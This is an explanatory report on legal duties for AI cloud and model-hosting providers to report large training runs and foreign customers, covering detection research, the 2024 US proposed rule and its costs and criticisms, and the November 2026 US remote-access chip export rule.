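# Reporting duties for AI cloud and model-hosting providers: compliance burdens and responses

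## What cloud and model-hosting providers can see, and what a reporting duty consists of

A reporting duty is a company's legal obligation to tell a public authority certain things it has learned about its customers, or about certain incidents it has suffered itself. Banks, tax advisers and drug wholesalers have had such duties for years, but they are newer for companies that sell computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) or host AI models. The US government made an early attempt in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. The order required developers to report any training run (the computation by which an AI model learns from data) of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it told the Department of Commerce to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained models on that scale. The idea of requiring such reports survived, although a new administration rescinded the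 order in January 2025.

A cloud provider here means a company that rents out computing power, storage or networking on which customers run their own software. Lawyers call this infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. A model host either stores AI models for others to download, or runs a model and gives or sells access to it.

Much of the thinking about what cloud and model-hosting providers could report goes back to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which argues that cloud providers could play roughly the role for AI that banks play against money laundering. The paper distinguishes keeping records, which a provider hands over only when a warrant or statute demands them, from sending reports unprompted. It suggests that record-keeping would be enough in many cases and that regulators might want unprompted reports for very large training runs, though either duty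 can cover only what the provider is able to know.

### One customer and six companies

Suppose a start-up wants to train a language model and publish it. It rents chips from a reseller, which buys computing power from a cloud provider and sells it on. The cloud provider keeps its servers in a building that belongs to a data-centre operator, and the chips came from a supplier such as Nvidia. When the model is ready, the start-up uploads it to a download site, and another company runs a copy and charges for access.

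The chip supplier knows least about the start-up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them, some through server builders such as Dell, and some through distributors who supply a scattered network of smaller dealers. For its own sales, the supplier has an order, an invoice, a delivery address and perhaps a statement of what the chips are for. After a resale, someone else holds the records. A physical inspection may not establish where the chips are either. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme in which dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines already shipped to China.

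The data-centre operator provides the building, power and cooling. Its customer is the cloud provider, so it may never hear of the start-up. But its electricity meters might be able to detect training, because the chips alternate between computing and pausing to exchange results about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a facility's power draw and found that a meter taking at least two readings a second could distinguish 96% or more of undisguised training runs from inference (the running of a finished model), with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They had no measurements from a real facility, and other loads with a similar cycle also set off their detector. Even with a perfect meter, the operator would know only that somebody in the building was training a model, not who it was.

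The cloud provider sees far more. Heim and colleagues drew up an inventory from privacy policies and from interviews with providers:

- Customer details, such as names, billing addresses, card data and internet addresses. Providers already collect these, and customers can fake many of them.
- Billing data: which hardware a customer asked for and for how many hours. Customers can hardly falsify this at all.
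- Readings from the cluster (the linked machines that work on a job together), such as power use and traffic between machines. Providers collect these to keep the service healthy. A customer can distort them, probably at some cost in speed.
- Readings from inside each machine, such as how busy its chips are. Some providers collect these.
- The customer's code, training data and settings. Providers do not collect these, and their systems and contracts generally stop them from looking.

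The last item is the important gap. Providers' terms typically let staff access customer data only with permission, to keep the cluster working, or when the law requires it. Encryption can block even that access. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, contain a "trusted execution environment", a sealed area of the hardware in which a customer can run code that the provider cannot read. Heim and colleagues suggested that the same hardware might also let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as which data went into it, without revealing anything else, but nobody had fully validated this in commercial use when they wrote.

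Billing data already goes a long way. Heim and colleagues use the term compute accounting for estimates of how much computation a customer has consumed, and the simplest version is a multiplication:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of use × share of the peak achieved

They estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of peak performance. If each chip's peak is 10^15 operations a second, the formula gives about 40,000 chips, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed peak. The formula gives an upper limit on the compute used in any single training run, because the customer may have divided the same chip-hours among dozens of small jobs. A customer can also stay under the threshold at each provider by spreading one run over several of them. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to monitor the rate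 of use as well as the total.

The cloud provider's customer is the reseller, so the provider has the machine readings and the reseller has the start-up's name, card and contract. The provider's know-your-customer check (collecting and verifying who a customer is and, for a company, who owns or controls it) may therefore identify the reseller but not the person using the chips. Avellar and Grunewald list audits of the capacity that cloud providers allot to customers as a possible remedy and rate them moderately effective and fairly intrusive. Some leading AI developers, by contrast, own their data centres or have close financial ties to the company that owns them, and Heim and colleagues point out that provider and customer then share an interest in a false report.

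Once a model is published, the download site (Hugging Face is the best known) holds its weights, the numbers learned in training. The site can open the files, test the model, read the description and count downloads, but it did not observe the training. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a training run as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The site can count the weights but must rely on the uploader for the number of tokens. It also cannot track a copy after download, when the model runs on a machine the site has no access to.

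The company that serves the model through an interface is the only one of the six that ordinarily handles users' prompts. It receives every prompt, generates every answer, and has its customers' account and payment details. Contracts may limit how long it keeps prompts and who may read them. If a customer is an app with a million users, the company may receive all their questions through one account without knowing who they are.

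### Telling training from other work

A duty to report large training runs assumes that someone in this chain can recognise one. The cloud provider is the obvious candidate, but it cannot tell from chip-hours alone what the chips were doing. It also needs what Heim and colleagues call workload classification, which means sorting a job into a category, such as training or inference, from its outward signs. In 2024 they cited classifiers that were about 95% accurate on research data, but warned that a 5% error rate might be too high when each mistake could cause a provider to report an innocent customer to a regulator.

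*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that identifies training jobs from network traffic. Engineers from Huawei Cloud helped build it, and it has run on a commercial-scale training platform since October 2024. The platform's staff know which machines each tenant rents but nothing about the jobs on them. The system puts two chips in the same group whenever they exchange traffic, then merges groups that occupy the same set of servers. In the evaluation, it identified every job correctly from one minute of network records. But the platform was for training, so the system had to separate training jobs from one another, which is easier than finding them among a cloud provider's other workloads. The tenants also had no reason to hide their jobs.

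Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used a classifier to identify training from nine routine chip readings, including power, temperature and memory use. The readings are taken from each chip once a second and reveal nothing about the customer's code or data. Across nine chip models, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training.

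Even a low false-positive rate can make most flags wrong when training runs are rare. Suppose a provider screens 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs. A classifier that catches about 99% of training runs and wrongly flags about 3% of other jobs would produce about 99 correct flags and 300 false ones, so about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. A real provider would do better, since it would screen only its largest customers and could watch them for longer than the half-minute windows behind the published figure. It would still be unwise to send the classifier's flags to a regulator automatically.

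Disguising training makes it harder to detect. The most effective disguise against Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was to train only a small add-on to the model and hide each update among long stretches of ordinary inference. Detection fell as low as 43% against an evader who had studied the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power cable of a single chip and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. A similar disguise reduced their detection to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power at each update restored it to at least 98%. The four disguises they tried also cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

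Gargiulo and Kulp prefer an outside probe because whoever controls a machine's software can forge its readings. This risk is serious when a regulator checks a cloud provider. It is smaller when a provider checks its own customers, as long as the provider controls the operating system. Rahman and Tajdari assume that it does, but this will not be true of every rental.

Two further doubts have no technical fix yet. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), advise verifiers to assume that many apparently separate cloud customers may be one actor who has split up a job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that training and inference will become so alike that rules can no longer rely on the distinction. For now, classification looks good enough to justify asking the customer about a workload. Heim and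 colleagues similarly proposed asking large customers to declare what they are doing, checking the declarations against the readings, and following up where the classifier is unsure.

### Kinds of report and the parts of a duty

Lawmakers can build a duty around four kinds of report, and the start-up could find itself in any of them.

A threshold report is due when a measurable quantity, such as an amount of money or computing power, passes a set level. The cloud provider files one because the start-up's run has passed 10^26 operations, whatever anyone thinks of the start-up. A suspicion report depends on the reporter's judgement that something may be wrong. The provider might file one because the start-up declared weather modelling, but its traffic looks like training and an unrelated company pays the bills. An arrangement report is due when a deal or structure has certain listed features,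 whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. A rule might list any lease of more than a set number of chips through a reseller in one country for a user in another. An incident report covers an event, usually one that has happened to the reporter, such as the theft of the start-up's weights from the provider's storage.

Each kind of report requires different information from the provider. Billing data is almost enough for a threshold report, and contracts are enough for an arrangement report. A suspicion report requires someone to combine several facts, which is hard when the reseller holds many of them.

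Whatever the kind, a working duty has to settle the same eight points. The right-hand column gives invented choices for the start-up's case.

| Part of the duty | What it settles | A possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Which company in the chain carries the duty | The cloud provider and its resellers |
| Trigger | What sets the duty off | A training run above 10^26 operations |
| Knowledge standard | What the reporter must know, or should have known, before the duty applies | It knew, or it ignored warning signs |
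| Deadline | How long the reporter has | 15 days |
| Recipient | Which authority gets the report | The commerce ministry |
| Penalty | What a missed or false report costs | A fine for each missed report |
| Safe harbour | When a reporter escapes liability for reporting in good faith or following set steps | The start-up cannot sue over an honest report |
| Confidentiality | Who may learn of the report | The provider may not tell the start-up |

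The knowledge standard probably deserves the most attention, because cloud providers have so much choice about what they know. If the duty covers only what a provider actually knows, the provider is safest if it never runs a classifier. US export law addresses a similar temptation among chip sellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a seller is responsible for what happens after a resale only if it has "knowledge" that the buyer means to divert the chips, but that "red flags" in a transaction oblige it to ask questions, and it may not "self-blind" by avoiding the relevant information. If the same standard applied to cloud providers, it would be unclear whether a traffic pattern that a provider could have analysed, but didn't, counts as a red flag. The 2024 US proposal included its own legal definitions on such points.

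### Why the number of reports proves little

A reporting duty can fail through under-reporting, where firms don't report matters the duty covers, or through defensive over-reporting, where they file reports of little or no value, mainly to avoid punishment for missing one. Economists have modelled defensive over-reporting by banks. Authorities often publish how many reports they receive, but that number alone doesn't show whether the duty is working.

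The total number of reports doesn't show whether companies are failing to report what they should or sending too many worthless reports. If N is the number of matters the duty covers, s is the share of them that companies report, and W is the number of worthless reports, the authority receives sN + W reports and can observe only the sum. Two countries could each receive 1,000 reports. In the first, companies reported 900 of 1,000 reportable matters and added 100 worthless reports. In the second, which has both problems, companies reported 100 of 5,000 reportable matters and added 900 worthless reports. A rise from one year to the next is also hard to interpret, because more wrongdoing, better detection and more fear of fines would each increase the total.

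Measuring over-reporting requires following up the reports to find out which were useful. Under-reporting is harder to measure because the unreported cases are missing from the files. An experiment on a single chip shows that a lack of alarms can be misleading. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the chip's electric current during the work its operator had declared, and built a monitor to flag departures from those recordings. With complete recordings, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day's test. Kimpson then left the idle chip out of the recordings used to train the monitor, but kept it in those used to set the alarm level. The alarm level rose, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on honest work, so its log looked the same as if there had been no hidden training.

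Kimpson exposed the blind monitor by testing it on known training, of which it flagged 0.17%, while the working monitor flagged 100%. A regulator could similarly plant test customers with a cloud provider. But this kind of test can miss some failures. When Kimpson added a small amount of training to the recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training but none of one kind of disguised training. A provider that reports every planted case may likewise be missing customers who try to hide.

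## The 2024 US proposal to make cloud providers report foreign AI training runs

The US proposal for such a duty grew out of a measure against foreign hackers, who were renting servers from American cloud providers, using them for an attack, and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Department of Commerce to make cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Executive Order 14110 added the duty to report foreign AI training runs in October 2023. Commerce combined the two in a single proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January 2024 and open for comment until 29 April.

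Most of the proposal concerns identity checks. The AI reporting requirement, which has its own section, 7.308, would have been of little use without them, because a report on a foreign training run has to name the customer.

### Identity checks, yearly certificates and resellers

The Department of Commerce proposed requiring every US cloud provider to run a written "customer identification program", its term for a know-your-customer procedure. The provider would first have to determine which customers were foreign. If a customer was a company, the provider would also have to check its beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25% of it. The rule would not apply to an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons.

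The provider would collect a foreign customer's name, street address, payment details, email address and phone number, as well as the IP address, date and time of every access to the account. It would verify the customer's identity before opening the account. Commerce let providers choose between documents and other methods, as long as they reached a "reasonable belief" that they knew who the customer was. It did not require national identity numbers because it considered that too burdensome. The proposal still went well beyond existing practice. When Commerce asked for views in 2021, commenters said that providers normally required an email address and a means of payment.

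The provider would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Once a year, the provider would certify to Commerce that its program complied. The certification would also describe the provider's tools for verifying customers and for detecting hacking and large training runs. It would list the provider's foreign resellers and give the number of foreign accounts the provider had failed to verify.

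A US reseller would have the same duties as any other provider. Foreign resellers are harder for an American regulator to reach, so the US provider would have to make sure that each of its foreign resellers ran an equivalent program, collect the reseller's certificate and send it to Commerce. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. This would have made it easier to trace who was using chips through a reseller. But Commerce decided that a foreign subsidiary of a US provider was not a US provider, so a customer who signed with the subsidiary might have fallen outside the rule, unless the subsidiary counted as a foreign reseller.

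A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the AI reports, by showing that it had a good program for deterring abuse.

### The report on a training run

Under section 7.308, a provider had to report any deal with a foreign person, or on a foreign person's behalf, that "results or could result" in someone training a large AI model with "potential capabilities" useful for hacking. Under the Department of Commerce's definition, such a model had to be capable of helping with hacking or related activities, from finding software vulnerabilities to spreading disinformation. It also had to either meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern". A dual-use foundation model has at least tens of billions of weights and performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security.

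A provider cannot test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Commerce promised to publish measurable conditions later and suggested that one might be the amount of computing power used in training, but the proposal gave no threshold. It also defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, so a small adjustment to an existing large model might have counted until Commerce set a threshold.

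Some worked examples show how far the duty reached. If a US company invested in a foreign one and paid partly in cloud credits, it had to report when it had reason to believe the credits would go toward training such a model. If a US company agreed to train a modest model for a foreign client and realised halfway through that the model would be more capable than planned, the deal became reportable at that point. If the chips were in a building owned by a third company, the company doing the training had to report, not the building's owner.

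The duty depended on a provider's "knowledge", a term Commerce borrowed from the export rules. A provider has knowledge if it is certain of a fact or aware of a high probability that the fact is true. Regulators may infer that awareness from a provider's conscious disregard of facts it knows or its wilful avoidance of facts. A provider that switched off a classifier to avoid learning about training runs would probably count as having knowledge, but it is less clear whether one that had never built a classifier would. Commerce asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model, but did not propose any. Its commentary on enforcement used a wider phrase than "knowledge", making it a violation not to report a transaction that a provider "knows or should know" about. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned in *First Proposed Rules Under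 Biden AI Order Issued* that providers would be responsible for determining whether a customer might be training a covered model.

The deadlines were short:

| Event | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A covered deal takes place, or the provider learns of one | The provider reports to Commerce | 15 days |
| A covered deal takes place at a foreign reseller, or the reseller learns of one | The reseller reports to the provider | 15 days |
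| The provider has a reseller's report | The provider sends it to Commerce | 30 days from the deal |
| Commerce asks for more information | The provider replies | 15 days from the request |
| The provider learns that a report was wrong | The provider corrects it | 15 days |

The third deadline was carelessly drafted, because it ran from the date of the deal rather than the date anyone learned of it. If a reseller discovered on day 40 that its customer was training a covered model, the provider would already have been ten days late.

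A report had to identify the customer and its beneficial owners in about as much detail as the identity checks required. It also had to give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, the chip model, the customer's arrangements for protecting the finished weights, and any security incidents in the past four years that had exposed weights or source code. A provider knows which chips it rents out and can estimate the operations, but it would have to ask the customer for most of the rest. Commerce did not require the report to state what the AI model was for.

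The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater. A wilful violation was a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

### Working out whether a run has passed 10^26 operations

If Commerce had adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations from Executive Order 14110, a training run at that threshold would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days, on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is roughly 32,000 chips for 90 days or 10,000 chips for most of a year.

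The provider can read the chip-days off its own bill, but the number of useful operations depends on how well the customer's software uses the chips. If a chip has a peak of 10^15 operations a second, 4 × 10^14 is 40% of the peak. The same bill could reflect much more or much less computation:

| Share of peak achieved | Operations in 2.9 million chip-days | Chip-days needed for 10^26 operations |
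|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 × 10^26 | 5.8 million |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.9 million |
| 60% | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.9 million |

A provider that assumes chips run at 60% of peak would begin reporting at a third of the chip-days of a provider that assumes 20%, and both could defend their assumption. The provider that assumes 60% would also report more customers who were below the threshold. For example, it would name a customer who had used 1.9 million chip-days at 20% of peak and had done only a third of the computation that the threshold requires. Commerce could have narrowed the difference between providers by fixing a standard utilisation figure for each type of chip, or by setting the threshold in chip-days.

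If the customer divides the run equally between two providers, each bills about 1.45 million chip-days, which at 40% of peak comes to half the threshold of 10^26 operations. Either provider would have to assume that the customer achieved 80% of peak to calculate from its own figures that the run reached the threshold, and 80% is implausibly high for a large training run. Banks have a similar problem with customers who split cash deposits to stay below a reporting limit.

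A customer can train a model with one provider for six weeks, save the weights, copy them to a second provider and continue there, with almost no loss of speed. Training on both providers' chips at the same time is awkward, because the chips have to exchange results constantly over a slow connection.

Section 7.308 may well have covered a training run split between two providers, since each deal "could result" in the training of a large model even though neither provider supplied all the computing power. But each provider would have had to report only what it had knowledge of, and half of a large run looks like a smaller run. To catch the customer, the providers would have had to ask it where else it was training, or Commerce would have had to collect reports at a lower threshold and add them together, and the proposal included neither measure.

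### What Commerce thought it would cost

The Department of Commerce estimated that the whole rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-off costs spread over ten years. The range is so wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would affect. Its low estimate of 25 firms included only core cloud providers. For its high estimate of 1,837, it added every US firm that the Census Bureau classed as a telecommunications reseller, though it acknowledged that most of them did not resell cloud services.

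This is how the estimate breaks down when one-off costs carry a discount rate of 7%. (The published low figure uses 3%, which makes it slightly smaller than the total here.)

| Yearly cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Writing an identity program | $25,122 | $2.3 million |
| Checking new accounts | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the program | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
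| Yearly certificates | $34,580 | $6.6 million |
| Teaching foreign resellers about the rule | $13,082 | $2.9 million |
| Processing reports, including those on AI training | $25,525 | $15.2 million |
| Total | $276,633 | $171.7 million |

The low end is hard to believe. At that end, 20 firms would each check 100 new accounts a year, or 2,000 for the entire American cloud industry. Commerce noted in the same document that four large providers dominate the market, and any one of them probably signs up far more foreign customers than that.

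The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized cloud, web-hosting and domain-name companies, instead disputed Commerce's estimate that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending between $500 and $4,500 on a single customer review. At $500 each, the 1.8 million checks in the high estimate would cost about $920 million instead of $71.5 million. However, the survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews, and a bank's review of a business client covers much more than an address and a payment card. The real cost would probably have been somewhere between the two estimates, and would have depended heavily on how much proof Commerce required for a "reasonable belief".

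The estimate for the AI reports has a more basic fault, because it leaves out the cost of detecting a training run. Commerce allowed 20 minutes for each report, the same as for an identity check. It budgeted 28 to 80 hours of staff time a year at each affected firm for processing both AI training reports and reports from foreign resellers. It estimated the number of affected firms from the share of providers that have a foreign reseller, which has no obvious connection with how many host large training runs.

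The estimate includes staff time only for operations managers and lawyers. It includes no software and no engineers to build or run a classifier, even though the yearly certificate required a provider to describe the tools it used to detect covered training runs. One full-time employee at Commerce's own rate for an operations manager, $118 an hour, would cost $236,000 a year, nearly as much as the low estimate for the whole industry.

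The 20-minute estimate is also doubtful for the report alone. A provider could probably fill in the form that fast if it already had every answer, but it would first have to ask the customer about weight security and past incidents, and decide whether to believe the replies. By contrast, Commerce allowed two of its own officials ten hours each to review a notification. It gave the government's total cost as $409,200, but its stated inputs (500 notifications, two officials, ten hours and $102.30 an hour) multiply to $1,023,000.

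The penalties make the low cost of a report more worrying, because together they would push providers to over-report. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 2.9 million chip-days would be worth about $139 million, and the maximum civil penalty for failing to report it would be twice that, about $278 million. If filing really costs $39, a provider that cares only about money should file whenever it sees more than about a one-in-seven-million chance of that penalty. In practice, a provider would also worry about annoying its customers, but the proposal had no penalty for an honest report that turned out to be unnecessary.

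### What the commenters said

The most serious objection was that providers could not obey section 7.308 without breaking the Stored Communications Act. This act restricts what companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public may tell the government about their customers. The government must generally get a subpoena, court order or warrant first. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a privacy group, pointed out that the act covers most cloud providers and that the proposed reports contained information it protects, such as names, addresses and payment details. Logs of internet addresses might require a court order. Commerce was relying on the president's general emergency powers over the economy, which the group argued could not override a specific statute. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, made the same objection and opposed the continuing collection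 of customers' internet addresses.

The Center for Democracy & Technology did not think record-keeping had this legal problem, so its argument is a reason to prefer record-keeping to unprompted reports. But the government has to suspect a customer before it can ask for its records, and a report is most useful when the government has never heard of the customer. An act of Congress could create an exception for training reports, which an executive order cannot do.

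Commenters also complained that the rule was unclear about which models it covered. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that existing models had "potential capabilities" that "could be used" for hacking, since any model that writes code can help an attacker. Because Commerce had included disinformation, the definition might also cover models that only generate text and images. BSA, another software trade association, suggested limiting the reports to foreign customers who use a very large, defined amount of computing power, such as 10^26 operations. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted providers to be allowed to rely on a customer's own certification about its model.

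BSA's suggestion would have removed most of the vagueness, though not the uncertainty about utilisation. The coalition's would have made compliance cheap, but a customer with something to hide would sign a false certificate. The two would work better together. Customers would have to complete a certificate once their billed computing power reached a fixed amount, and the provider would check their answers against its own readings.

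The identity checks drew the widest opposition. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that a provider cannot know which customers are foreign without checking all of them, including Americans. Without a safe harbour, it warned, well-funded providers would "overreach by default" and small ones would face constant legal uncertainty. It also objected that Commerce had included content delivery networks (which keep copies of web pages close to readers) and proxy services, although customers do not normally run their own software on either.

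The Center for Democracy & Technology examined how customers could prove they were American. A US driving licence would not be enough, because foreign visitors can get one. That leaves passports, green cards and possibly birth certificates. Providers would probably keep copies in case of an audit, and those copies would attract the hackers the rule was meant to stop. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) also warned of a threat to online speech. ITIF's *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021), a think tank's response to the earlier consultation, had already warned that identity checks were complex and created new risks.

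Some also doubted that the checks would work. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which had concluded in September 2023 that identity checks on foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. Some commenters had told Commerce in 2021 that hackers were skilled enough to evade such checks.

This is a good argument about hackers, who need one cheap server for a few days and can rent it with a stolen card, but it is much weaker for large training runs. A customer that needs 32,000 chips for three months has to negotiate a contract and pay more than $100 million, and it can't abandon its account and open another the next day. It could still hide behind a front company, so the provider would need to look closely at the company's beneficial owners. But few customers would need this check, and one costing thousands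 of dollars would be trivial compared with the bill. By putting hackers and AI developers under the same identity rule, Commerce left its plan for identifying AI developers, the easier task, open to objections about identifying hackers.

The academic case for identity checks was about AI from the start. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed that the US government ensure that companies renting out computing power check their customers, as banks do. The checks could give the public more oversight of the most advanced AI development, give warning of sudden advances, and close loopholes in export controls, since a company that may not buy a chip may still be able to rent one. In a later comment to the government, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, Heim and Egan added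 that providers can restrict or cut off a customer's access at any time. They wanted controls that targeted the most intensive users, whereas the identity checks in the 2024 proposal also applied to free trial accounts.

Other supporters had different reasons. In the 2021 consultation, many commenters favoured broad record-keeping, and some hoped it would help the police identify website owners, which European privacy law had made harder. The Motion Picture Association argued that web hosting and domain registration should also count as cloud services.

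### After January 2025

The Department of Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. That removed the instruction to require the AI reports, but the identity checks kept their legal basis because Trump left in place Executive Order 13984, which he had issued himself. Commerce had cited Executive Order 13984, not 14110, as authority for the proposed regulations, along with another order on technology supply chains and two emergency-powers statutes. It could perhaps have tried to defend the AI reports on that basis too, though the conflict with the Stored Communications Act would have remained.

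Two other proposals from 2024 assigned reporting and record-keeping duties differently. In September, Commerce proposed requiring US developers of very large models and US owners of very large computing clusters to report on their own activities every quarter. A developer knows how many operations it has used and which providers it has rented from, so it can report a training run accurately without estimating utilisation, even if the run is split. But a developer can lie about its own work, and this duty would not have reached a foreign company that rented American chips. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed the same month, would have required operators of computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep records that the state's attorney general could ask to see. This requirement applied to American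 and foreign customers alike, so operators would not have needed to establish a customer's nationality.

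## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

In November 2026, the Department of Commerce again addressed rented computing power, this time through export law. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule came into force on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027.

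The new rule covers chips in data centres outside the United States, whereas the 2024 proposal covered American cloud providers and their foreign customers. It relies mainly on licences, which a company must get from the bureau before it supplies a large amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. Because licensing works only if someone finds out who is renting the chips, the rule also creates duties to report, keep records and question customers.

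### Why the government turned to rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the restrictions. Sellers could no longer send the chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The 2023 rule did not specify whether this covered a Chinese company that only rented time on the chips. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the official position for nearly twenty years had been that providing cloud computing was not an export. Chinese companies therefore appeared free to rent the restricted chips in Malaysia or Singapore.

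Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. The National Law Review article attributes this partly to new data centres built to serve Chinese customers and partly to smuggling. Import figures do not show how much is due to each. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that the chip controls are meant to stop.

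In its last week, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries: 18 allies that could buy freely, arms-embargoed countries that could expect a refusal, and all others, each with its own quota. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and issued guidance that directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. The November 2026 rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

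In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security loosened one control on chip exports to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips with a case-by-case review. The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), limited shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to US customers. An independent laboratory had to test every shipment, and the buyer had to screen for unauthorised remote users. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, a machine-written summary, adds that exporters must give the bureau lists of intended remote users. If that is correct, these licences already carried a customer-reporting duty.

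To justify the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation, and that this is equally true when the chips are in another country. A ban on buying chips achieves much less if the same company can rent them across the border. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the official announcement, presents the rule as aligning the treatment of remote access with existing controls on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

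But a provider can cut off a renter at any time, as Heim and Egan noted, which is a reason to supervise rentals rather than prohibit them. The rule allows for this because the bureau will judge each licence application separately. The rule also exempts small amounts of computing power.

### What 12 million aggregate TPP means

The licence requirement depends on how much computing power a data centre provides to what can be called covered companies: those whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP stands for total processing performance, a rating that export law gives to each type of chip:

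TPP = trillions of operations per second at peak × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the advanced chips in a group. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758, so 758 H100s exceed the limit. The National Law Review article makes the same conversion for other hardware:

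| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 (95 eight-chip servers) |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of AI developers. Its servers would draw about 1 megawatt, a tenth of the level in the May 2025 guidance. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $13 million a year to rent. Running for 90 days at 40% of peak, they would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly 2% of the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110, which they would need more than ten years to reach.

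Aggregate TPP is easier to apply as a trigger than a number of operations, because an operator can add it up from an inventory and a rental contract without estimating how efficiently the customer's software uses the chips. But it doesn't account for how long the customer rents the chips. A company that rents 700 H100s for three years can do far more computing than one that rents 800 for a weekend, but only the second has access to more than 12 million TPP.

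In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low" and expects more companies to reach it than would have reached the limit in the AI Diffusion Rule. The earlier rule let a buyer receive chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). But that allowance covered purchases by ordinary buyers in most of the world. The new limit counts only what covered companies can use, so it does not restrict the size of a data centre without such customers.

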